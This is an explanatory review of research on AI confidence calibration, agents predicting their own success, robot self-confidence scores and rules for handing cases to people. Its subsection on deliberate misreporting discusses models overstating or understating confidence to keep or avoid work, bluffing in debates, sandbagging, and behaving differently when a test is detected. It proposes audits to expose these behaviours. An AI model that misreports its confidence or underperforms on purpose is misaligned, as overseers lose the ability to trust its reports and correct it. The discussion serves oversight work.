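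Training a model to rate its confidence in single answers didn't make it better at choosing between two questions, or vice versa. The training seems to have taught separate routines for using whatever information was there. If it had made a shared internal estimate more accurate, both judgements should have improved. Training on both together gave better ratings for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but it made Llama slightly worse at comparing questions. Developers who want a model to decide when to hand over a case should therefore train and test it on that decision, rather than assume that good confidence ratings will carry over.

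### Matching words to internal uncertainty

Some researchers try to make a model's wording faithful, meaning that it expresses as much doubt as the model has internally. They usually measure internal doubt by how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. If a model names Vermeer in six answers out of ten, "It was probably Vermeer" is more faithful than "It was Vermeer". A less specific answer can also express doubt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of replying "Sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date. Liu and colleagues report that prompting models to reflect on their own thinking can make their wording more faithful.

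Faithfulness differs from calibration because it compares a report with the model's internal state, not with the facts. A model that names Rembrandt ten times out of ten is faithful if it gives that answer without hedging, even though the answer is wrong. Machine B, which reported 81% for every case, was perfectly calibrated, but its reports would be unfaithful if its internal certainty varied from case to case.

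Steyvers and colleagues measured the practical difference by leaving out the step that converts agreement into accuracy. If eight of ten answers agreed, the model learned to report about 80%, however often such answers were right. This made no clear difference to AUROC2, but calibration error was much higher:

| Test questions | Trained to report agreement | Trained to report accuracy |
|---|---|---|
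| Academic subjects | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| School maths | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Trivia | 0.23 | 0.08 |

As with machines A and C, the difference matters to someone who takes the confidence numbers at face value, but it hardly matters when a cut-off is set from past cases.

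## Confident errors, unfamiliar conditions and long tasks

A confidence cut-off based on past cases works only if errors come with lower confidence than correct answers and new cases resemble the old ones. Some errors come with high confidence however engineers measure it, and a change in conditions can alter how often answers with a given confidence score are correct. Long tasks add difficulty because the model has to judge a whole chain of actions instead of a single answer.

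### Errors that come with high confidence

Asking a model the same question many times shows how consistent it is, not whether it is right. If it gives a particular wrong answer with probability r each time, the chance that n answers all agree on it is rⁿ. With r = 0.99 and ten answers, that is 90%. More samples only bring the measured agreement closer to r. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly every time, and repeats the same wrong answer every time on each of 5 others. If a clinic accepts only unanimous answers, at least 5 errors will get through, however many samples it takes.

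Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found high-certainty errors even on questions that a model can answer, which suggests that such errors are not all false facts picked up in training. They chose questions that small open models had consistently answered correctly over six attempts, then put a harmless introduction before each one. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, with a few spelling mistakes in the text. Some of the answers were then wrong. Even with the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from the right ones, 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were above it. This happened whether they measured certainty by token probability, by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens or by semantic entropy.

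Some of the high-certainty errors also recurred when the introduction changed. Of the trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong with high certainty under at least one of the two introductions, 27% were wrong with high certainty under both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was about 4%. Of the filters the researchers tested, repeated sampling let the most errors through. In the final version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues add a probe that catches high-certainty errors better than existing methods do. The 10% to 40% figure applies only to questions the models had shown they could answer, so it isn't an estimate of how common confident errors are in general.

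One likely source of confident errors is an association that is real but irrelevant. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. A model relying on this link can correctly write that he studied in Chicago or wrongly write that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether the model's internal activity differs between the two cases.

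They gave LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual statements to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output more than it did for the average right answer, they classed the error as "associated". LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others, such as guessing a birthplace for someone it had learned almost nothing about. The hidden states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for right answers, while the other errors formed a cluster of their own. The table shows how well several signals separated LLaMA's right answers from each kind of error, as AUROC2:

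| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| How often people look up the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Some of the resemblance comes from the sorting rule, which picks out errors that depend heavily on the subject's name, as right answers do. But the researchers found the same pattern when they disrupted the hidden states directly, a test that was not used for the sorting.

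They then trained LLaMA to decline questions, using examples of the other errors. It declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions with associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no better than chance at telling associated errors from right answers. Training it on associated errors increased the share of those questions it declined only to 33%.

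Like the Gemma experiments, other studies have found signals related to truth inside models. Ashuach and colleagues describe work by Orgad and others in which a model's internal activity encoded the right answer even though its output was wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that when post-trained Qwen and Llama models gave false answers, they had already put substantial probability on the right answer in 16% to 47% of cases, a share that grew with model size. According to *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), the doubt in a model's wording is only moderately related to its internal uncertainty, and the mismatch between them predicts false answers better than internal uncertainty does alone.

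These findings are compatible with Cheang's. A network can give some probability to the right answer without containing any sign that it is right. A probe can also do well on a mixed set of questions mainly by detecting subjects the model knows little about, since 84% of LLaMA's errors involved such subjects. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence on new topics follows how settled an answer is. Still, the probe's score of 0.69 on associated errors is well above chance, so the network seems to contain some information about truth. Both models are small and old, and larger ones may contain more. Cheang and colleagues recommend scoring detectors separately on the two kinds of error and adding outside checks, such as looking facts up.

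### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system meets in use and those it was trained or tested on. Some shifts are harmless. Machine A, described earlier, reported 95% confidence on 60 cases and 60% on the other 40, and was right about that often in each group. If a clinic starts to receive a larger share of hard cases, A's overall accuracy will fall, but both confidence levels can remain correct.

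Now suppose the clinic buys a new scanner, and A is right on only half of the new images that it rates at 95%. If these make up a quarter of the cases with that rating, its accuracy there falls to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 84%. A still reports 95%. Calibration on old data records how often past answers with a given confidence were right:

P_old(right | confidence = c)

A handoff rule needs P_new, the probability that an answer given with confidence c is correct in new cases. Engineers can estimate it from old data only if answers with confidence c are correct as often in new cases as in old ones. They can only assume this or check it on new cases with known answers.

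In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary pictures but poorly on distorted ones, and ensembles generally did best.

Even a small change in a prompt's wording can change which questions a language model gets wrong. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, the child's introduction and the students' introduction produced lists of errors that shared only 30% to 50% of their questions. A test with one introduction would have missed many of the errors that appeared with the other.

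Updating a model can also make an old cut-off useless. About 20% of the wrong answers from the basic version of Mistral 7B had a token probability of 0.5 or more. After post-training, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives a more extreme example from training an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions. Before training, the agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence. Afterwards, they were worse than chance in two of three environments, with scores of 0.40 and 0.43, because they were most concentrated on steps that led to failure. A developer who kept using the old signal would have handed over the wrong cases.

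Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm before anyone has labeled the new cases. Many measure how far an input lies from the training data, often using the model's hidden states. If training scans average 100 on some internal measure, with a standard deviation of 10, a scan that measures 145 is 4.5 standard deviations away and should set off the alarm. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also flag unfamiliar inputs, and some robots compare their internal models' predictions with what their sensors then record.

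An alarm like this shows that an input is unusual, not that the answer is wrong. A subject's popularity on Wikipedia works as a crude detector of unfamiliar inputs. LLaMA got only 5% of the statements about the least popular subjects right, so handing all of them to a person would sacrifice few correct answers. It got 52% right for the most popular subjects, and 14% of its answers about them were associated errors. The detector would miss those errors because the subjects are familiar. Such detectors can therefore supplement a confidence estimate but not replace it.

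### Judging a long task

An agent with a 2% chance of error at each step is right 98% of the time, but over 50 steps its chance of making no mistake is only

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If it corrected half of them, the effective error rate would be 1% and the chance of success about 61%. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of tasks, it would succeed in 98%. Good calibration at each step therefore isn't enough to estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed. The agent also has to estimate how its errors combine and whether it will notice them.

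Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of success while fixing problems in real software. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a program, and gave a new estimate after each call. For only four of the ten models, the final estimate was clearly better than the first at separating successes from failures, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their estimates better at separating successes from failures. But it also rose slowly on the other tasks, which eventually cancelled that improvement.

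In another experiment, models received nine offers in a row to write a short program, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Even Sonnet hardly improved at telling which tasks it could solve, but it became more cautious and so accepted fewer of the tasks it was least sure about. Feedback had a similar effect on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's human participants, who reduced their overall confidence without getting better at noticing difficulty.

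Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success at several points:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate after 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
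| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work, about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, and rose again once there was a finished product to inspect. At the 75% mark, GPT's and Claude's average estimates were fairly close to the truth, but their AUROC2 was only 0.53 and 0.52. The estimates may have followed how finished the work looked rather than how good it was.

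This seems to conflict with Barkan's finding that Sonnet's confidence rose. The two experiments used different tasks and models. In Barkan's, the model doing the work judged itself, while in Kaddour's, a second copy of the model read an unfinished record of the work. In both experiments, a change in confidence during the task was a poor reason to stop the agent or call a person.

For all three models, estimates made before starting a task separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, for example). With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it is the opposite of what Fleming and Daw found in people, whose judgments improved after they had made a decision. The models may have given less weight to a task's difficulty once they had produced a plausible-looking solution.

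Asking the second copy to search for bugs helped somewhat. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the result and gave it 25%, and the change did fail. Overall, the instruction reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but only by lowering all its estimates about equally. Relabelling the original numbers would have reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed tasks, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

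Agreement between different models gave little protection against wrong predictions. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of them, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Training and probing agents

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that methods designed for single answers don't account for how errors build up over a task. They train a separate predictor on signals from the agent's whole run. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared this approach with probes on hidden states, using three small coding models and three kinds of programming task. The best probe-based method reached an AUROC2 of 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the method by Zhang and colleagues and 0.45 to 0.70 for token probability. These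 scores are encouraging, but the test tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks, so they don't show whether the probes would work under new conditions. The probes also used the complete run, so they are more useful for checking finished work than for interrupting an agent early.

Hathidara tried to improve the agent's own reports. He rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating confidence at each step that matched whether the whole attempt succeeded, using the Brier score. The table shows AUROC2 on recorded attempts, with a simple predictor for comparison that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output:

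| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks described in text | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Simulated online shop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple predictor did better in two of the three environments, presumably because an attempt that is still going after many steps has often gone wrong. The trained confidence still carried some information after Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, with scores of 0.63 to 0.81. A high score on a benchmark for agents may therefore reflect little more than how long the agent has been working.

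He also trained an agent as it carried out the household tasks, and compared attempts at the same task. From the first step, the agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Such an agent could pass difficult tasks to a person at the start. It would be less reliable at calling for help when an attempt at a manageable task went wrong.

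### Debates and long reasoning

Confidence can also rise when a model meets opposition. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win a debate, so well-calibrated estimates must average 50%, however hard the topic. The models' estimates averaged 73% after the opening speeches and 83% at the end. In 37 of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher.

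When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence still rose from 64% to 75%. Even when the instructions said the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose from 50% to 57%. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so people share the initial overconfidence. All ten models date from early 2025 or before. Debating also requires a model to argue for one side, which may inflate its confidence more than ordinary work would.

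Written reasoning might have a similar effect if a model uses it to defend an early mistake. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, which means that the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Liu and colleagues describe other work in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on them.

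But *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved as they reasoned, and got worse when the researchers removed steps such as backtracking and trying alternatives. Similarly, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered confidence and improved calibration on tasks with several valid solutions.

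These results don't necessarily conflict. Reasoning may correct or flag many errors, which improves the average, and still make the model more confident in the errors that remain. Those remaining errors matter most for a handoff because a confidence cut-off will miss them. On Barkan's software tasks, however, reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning increased overconfidence. However, the models were guessing how confident climate scientists were in published statements, which differs from judging their own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49% to 89% when it could search the web, perhaps because the scientists' ratings appear in the published reports. The study is better evidence for letting models look things up than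 for limiting how long they reason.

### Whether a model might misreport on purpose

A model could overstate its confidence to keep a task, or understate it to avoid one. In Barkan's experiment with paid offers, the models' stated confidence strongly predicted which offers they accepted, and they chose roughly as a risk-averse person who believed those numbers would. This suggests that the reports were sincere, at least in a setting with no obvious reason to misreport. In the debates, the models' private notes sometimes disagreed with the confidence they stated, which could reflect either bluffing or plain error. There was little sign of bluffing at the opening, when stated confidence averaged 63.5% if both sides could see the numbers and 64.1% if the numbers were private.

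Another concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a particular score would need to know which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would score well below its target, and testers would probably notice. Better self-assessment would make handoffs safer, but it could also make sandbagging harder to detect.

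Operators can't tell from a single report whether a wrong confidence score is a mistake or a deception, but comparing many reports with outcomes can expose both. The comparison has to include cases the machine kept with high confidence, because its confident errors won't appear among the cases it hands over. If 1% of the kept cases were wrong, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Operators should also record what the machine would have answered in the cases it hands over, so they can tell whether it could have handled them correctly. The checks should use ordinary cases that the machine can't recognize as tests, in case it behaves differently when it detects one.

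## Self-confidence measures in robots and autonomous vehicles

The language-model agents in the last section were poor at predicting whether they would complete a long task. A robot that plans with an explicit model of the world can calculate such a prediction by simulating the whole task many times before starting and counting how often the plan fails. Engineers call this kind of assessment machine self-confidence. It applies to a whole task, such as a delivery, while the measures in earlier sections mostly applied to single answers.

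The term "self-confidence" comes from a 2015 paper by Hutchins, Cummings and two colleagues, who wanted to show operators the limits of a system's competence. They designed a display called the Trust Annunciator Panel, which Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) describe in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) point out in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that experts had to set the panel's values in advance for every situation the system might meet. A delivery robot in a town the experts had not considered would have had no value to display.

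A group centred on the University of Colorado Boulder has since developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a way for the robot to compute the values itself. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account.

### Competence depends on a standard

Israelsen and colleagues define competence as how well a system can achieve the outcomes and behaviour that some standard requires. A person sets the standard, so the same delivery truck could meet one person's standard and fail another's. The owner of a doughnut shop might judge the truck by how many doughnuts arrive undamaged, while a city official might judge it by complaints from other drivers.

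Competence also depends on the setting. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on machines that report their own competence. 5G Technology World's *Fostering human machine partnerships* gives an example from the programme in which someone must choose between two self-driving cars for a night trip. Knowing how well each car drives by day may be little help in making that choice.

### A doughnut truck and a motorcycle gang

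Israelsen and colleagues illustrate their method with a self-driving truck that has to deliver doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A human dispatcher can approve or cancel each trip. The truck's software treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- The states are the possible situations, here the positions of the truck and the gang.
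- The actions are what the truck can do at each step: go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put.
- The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The gang's movements are uncertain, and the truck may not end up where it steered.
- The rewards are points for good and bad results. The truck gets 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every step it spends on the road.

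A program called a solver then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. For a large road network, an exact solution can take too long to compute, so the solver has to approximate.

### The outcome score

The outcome score measures whether the results of the plan are likely to be good enough. The dispatcher first sets a minimum acceptable total reward, z\*. If z\* is 0, the truck has to arrive within 10 steps without being caught, because ten steps use up the 1,000 points for arriving. The software then simulates the trip many times and computes two averages over all the runs:

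U = average amount by which the reward exceeds z\* (counting 0 for runs below it)

L = average amount by which the reward falls short of z\* (counting 0 for runs above it)

The ratio U/L is 1 when gains and shortfalls balance, but it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to read. Taking its logarithm and applying an S-shaped function puts it on a scale from −1 to 1:

score = 2 / (1 + e^(−log(U/L))) − 1 = (U − L) / (U + L)

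Suppose 100 simulated trips turn out like this:

| Result | Trips | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Truck arrives after 4 steps | 60 | 1,000 − 400 = 600 |
| Truck arrives after 12 steps | 10 | 1,000 − 1,200 = −200 |
| Gang catches truck after 3 steps | 30 | −1,000 − 300 = −1,300 |

With z\* = 0, U is 0.6 × 600 = 360 and L is 0.1 × 200 + 0.3 × 1,300 = 410. The score is −50/770, or about −0.06. The truck meets the standard on 60% of trips, but the other trips fall short by enough to make the score slightly negative. If the dispatcher would accept a delivery within 13 steps, z\* drops to −300. U becomes 550, L becomes 300, and the score rises to 0.29, even though the truck and the simulated trips are the same.

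In the paper's simulations, the score was lower on more difficult road networks. It was −1 on a network where the truck could not escape the gang, also negative on one with few routes, and positive on one with several ways round the gang. The truck used the best possible policy each time, so the differences came from the roads.

Unlike confidence in the sense used so far, this score isn't a probability. An even chance of finishing 25 points above the standard or 5 below scores 0.67, and so does a 99% chance of finishing 10 points above with a 1% chance of finishing 198 below. A dispatcher might accept the first gamble but refuse the second. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest calculating the score for several standards or giving large deviations more weight.

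They also describe a simpler version that ignores the size of gains and losses. If p is the share of simulated trips that meet the standard, the score becomes p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.20 for the truck above. This score can be converted back into a probability of success, so testers can compare it with real results using the Brier score. For a handoff, it might be best to show the dispatcher both p and the likely loss from a failure.

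### Solver quality and three unfinished factors

The outcome score is one of five factors:

| Factor | Question | Status in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Are the likely results good enough? | Implemented |
| Solver quality | Is the planning software good enough for this task? | Implemented |
| Model quality | Does the robot's model match the real world? | Proposals only |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Does the task as programmed match what the person wants? | Proposals only |
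| Past experience | How did similar tasks go before? | Proposals only |

Solver quality matters because a low outcome score can have more than one cause. On the easiest of the three road networks, the researchers also tried a policy from a solver that hadn't finished. Every simulated trip ended with a negative reward and the score was −1, the same as on the hopeless network. A dispatcher who saw only this score might cancel the trip when the solver only needed more computing time.

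To measure solver quality, the software compares the rewards from the truck's own solver with those from a slower, trusted one. The comparison depends on how much the two distributions of rewards overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the range of rewards across many tasks. The result runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the two solvers are equally good. Running the trusted solver before every trip would remove the benefit of using a faster one, so engineers run it in advance on many practice networks and train a second model to predict its performance on a new network.

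The researchers varied how many moves ahead the truck's solver looked. On a network with 13 intersections, solvers that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead were about as good as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only solvers that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it. A solver that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead, possibly because limited lookahead made the truck hesitate and lose points. So a solver that works well on a small network may be inadequate on a larger one, and looking further ahead doesn't always improve it.

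The prediction of the trusted solver's results was fairly crude. It was based on 341 random networks and used only two features, the number of intersections and the probability that the truck goes where it steers. It did not include the gang's starting position, which Israelsen and colleagues agree is probably relevant.

The other three factors are harder to compute because they concern how people described the task to the robot. Engineers could measure model quality by comparing the model's predictions with records of real trips, but no records exist before the first trip. To assess alignment, they would have to check that the model includes everything the dispatcher cares about and that the rewards reflect the dispatcher's preferences. Past experience could include reports from other trucks, such as a report that the gang has started waiting in ambush to save fuel.

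### When the robot's model is wrong

That ambush shows the approach's main weakness: the score can be badly wrong if the model behind the simulations is wrong. Suppose the truck's model assumes that the gang always gives chase. In simulation, the truck arrives after 4 steps on 98 of 100 trips, and the gang catches it after 3 steps on the other two. With z\* = 0, the outcome score is 0.92. If the gang is actually waiting in ambush and catches the truck on 30 of 100 trips, the score should be 0.04. Running a million simulations would only make the wrong score more precise, much as asking a language model the same question again only confirms a consistent mistake.

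Israelsen and colleagues compare this danger to people who are bad at a job and too ignorant to notice. They say the framework has two safeguards. A low model-quality score would be a reason to distrust a high outcome score, and the robot can't make itself look competent by lowering the standard, because a person sets it. They concede that this protection is limited, since most of the data still come from the robot's own version of the task. They therefore want testers to compare the scores with real results, and they accept that a system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

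This is a fair reply, but the more important safeguard depends on a factor the paper doesn't implement. Even a good measure of model quality would only lower the dispatcher's trust in the outcome score, and the dispatcher still wouldn't know what the score should have been.

*Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023) has the robot check whether the assumptions behind its design still hold, such as that its sensors work or that the floor is level. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot depends on too many assumptions to list, and that breaking one doesn't always cause failure. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, add a second model that learns to judge the robot's first self-assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a robot arm, the second model matched standard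 methods at correcting calibration. It also separated successes from failures very well, even when the first assessment was much worse at this. Like the separate error predictors for language models, the second model has to learn from examples, so it may not help with kinds of failure that are missing from them.

### Updating the assessment during a mission

An assessment made before a mission can soon become outdated, for example if falling debris blocks a search-and-rescue robot's path. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) implements a version of the model-quality factor to detect such changes. This measure compares the robot's position with the position its model predicted, and computes the probability of a result at least as unusual as the one observed.

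For example, suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 6 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the robot has covered only 4 metres. The probability of being at least 2 metres off in either direction is about 4.6%, so model quality is 0.046. If the engineers set a threshold of 0.05, the robot updates its model with whatever it has sensed, simulates the rest of the task and reports a new outcome score.

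The team tested the check on a small wheeled robot, in simulation and in a laboratory, with 20 runs for each condition. These are the average model-quality values:

| What the robot's model contained | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate information about rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| No information about the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| No information about an obstacle blocking the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

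The check could therefore detect a wrong model, though less clearly on the real robot. It took 0.003 seconds, but simulating the rest of the task again took 46 seconds on average. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which kept the outcome score more accurate but took more time. A 46-second delay may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car in moving traffic.

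In a demonstration with ten runs, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot's reported confidence fell to "very bad", a supervisor steered the robot round the box by remote control, and its confidence returned to "very good". The supervisor was Conlon, who had helped to design the system, so the demonstration doesn't show how an ordinary operator would react. The robot also identified the box from a printed tag, which real debris doesn't have. Conlon and colleagues note that a sensor may not distinguish a cardboard box from a block of concrete.

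A check like this can react only after something unexpected appears in the robot's measurements. If the model lacks a crater that the sensors can't detect, the robot will move as predicted until it falls in. The check is most useful for problems that slow a robot down or push it off course before they do serious damage.

The method also works with other kinds of machines. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System*, applied the outcome score to an uncrewed surveillance aircraft and found that the score reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve its mission.

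### Whether the reports help operators

In the largest experiment, which Israelsen ran for a doctoral thesis, 255 paid online participants acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. For each of 40 deliveries, they decided whether to send the truck. They lost many points if the gang caught it and a few if they cancelled the delivery. Some participants saw the outcome score, the solver-quality score or both, translated into words, and others saw neither. The reports had a strong positive effect on participants' total scores, a weaker one on how much they trusted the truck, and almost none on how long they took to decide. The deliveries were simulated, so the truck's model was presumably accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people can use good reports, but it does not show how they would cope with reports based on an inaccurate model.

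In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could let it drive itself, steer it themselves or abort the mission. They lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move, so steering across the full 30-square width would have lost them about as many points as aborting. Before some missions the robot reported its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw reports based on 100 simulations of the task, and others saw reports picked at random.

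Reports based on simulations led to significantly fewer failures than no reports. Participants also aborted more missions, so some of the improvement probably came from giving up on difficult ones. Aborting may be the right decision for an expensive robot in a crater field, but avoiding a failure this way does not complete the mission. The reports did not significantly change how reliable or capable participants thought the robot was, whereas its driving had a large effect.

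The experiment may also have used a wrong model by accident. For about half of the participants, the robot followed its planned policy only half the time and otherwise moved at random. But as Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the simulations used to produce the reports had the robot always follow the policy. If so, many of the supposedly accurate reports were too confident, and truly accurate ones might have helped more.

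Participants did more of the steering themselves when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and left more of it to the robot when it reported "fair" or better. They tended to do this whether or not the reports were accurate. A robot with a wrong model could therefore discourage its operator from taking over when help is needed. Each participant completed only a few short missions, though, and people who worked with the same robot for months might learn to ignore inaccurate reports.

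Other research suggests that how a system presents its confidence also matters. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes research by McGuirl and Sarter on a display of a system's confidence that updated continually and showed the recent trend. It helped people match their trust to the system's reliability better than a less informative display did. The presentation also cites Okamura and Yamada, who recommend prompting people only when their trust seems wrong. An operator supervising several robots might find such prompts easier than watching a confidence display for each one.

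## Deciding when a machine should hand over

In the last section, dispatchers and supervisors decided what to do about a robot's report. An automatic handoff instead needs a rule that engineers set in advance, and the simplest is a confidence cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how accurate the person is, how much harm an error does and how much the person's time costs.

### Deriving the threshold

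Suppose a machine has a probability p of being right about a case, and the person who would take it over has a probability h. An error costs L, whoever makes it, and each referral costs c. On average, keeping the case costs (1 − p)L and referring it costs (1 − h)L + c. Referring is cheaper when

(1 − h)L + c < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

p < h − c/L

Take machine A from the scoring example, which is right on 95% of its 60 easy scans and 60% of its 40 hard ones, and reports exactly that confidence. Let h be 0.80, L 100 and c 5. The threshold is then 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so A keeps the 60 easy scans and refers the 40 hard ones:

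| | Scans referred | Expected errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handoff | 0 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Machine A with the threshold | 40 | 11 | 1,300 |
| Everything to the person | 100 | 20 | 2,500 |

Machine A makes 3 errors on the scans it keeps, and the person makes 8 on the rest. Machine C gives the same answers but reports 99% and 95% confidence. If the clinic treats those figures as accurate, C refers no scans and the cost stays at 1,900. The same happens with machine B, which reports 81% on every scan.

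The formula assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to a missed cancer, 100 to a false alarm and 5 to a referral, and a scan has a 10% chance of showing cancer. The machine can answer "healthy" with 90% confidence, well above the threshold, but the expected loss of that answer is 100. The expected loss of answering "cancer" is 90. Referring the scan to a person who is right on 80% of cancers and 80% of healthy scans has an expected loss of 43, made up of 20 for missed cancers, 18 for false alarms and 5 for the referral. The machine should therefore refer the scan despite its high confidence.

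### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who had worked on character recognition in the 1950s, described the classic rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine can reject a case at a fixed cost, d, and nobody else appears in the formula. It should reject when (1 − p)L is greater than d, or

p < 1 − d/L

This is the handoff rule with the total loss from a referral combined into one number, d. In the example, the person's expected errors add 20 and their time adds 5, so d is 25 and the threshold is again 0.75. If the person never made mistakes, d would be 5 and the threshold would rise to 0.95.

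Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, point out that their more general handoff problem reduces to Chow's when the penalty for using the expert is constant. In practice, this assumes the person is equally reliable on every case.

Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 80%, where it doesn't matter whether the machine's probability is above 88% or above 96%. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, conclude that confidence has to be well calibrated only near the threshold. This makes the engineers' job easier, but if the clinic changes how it weighs errors against handoffs, the threshold moves and confidence has to be well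 calibrated near the new one.

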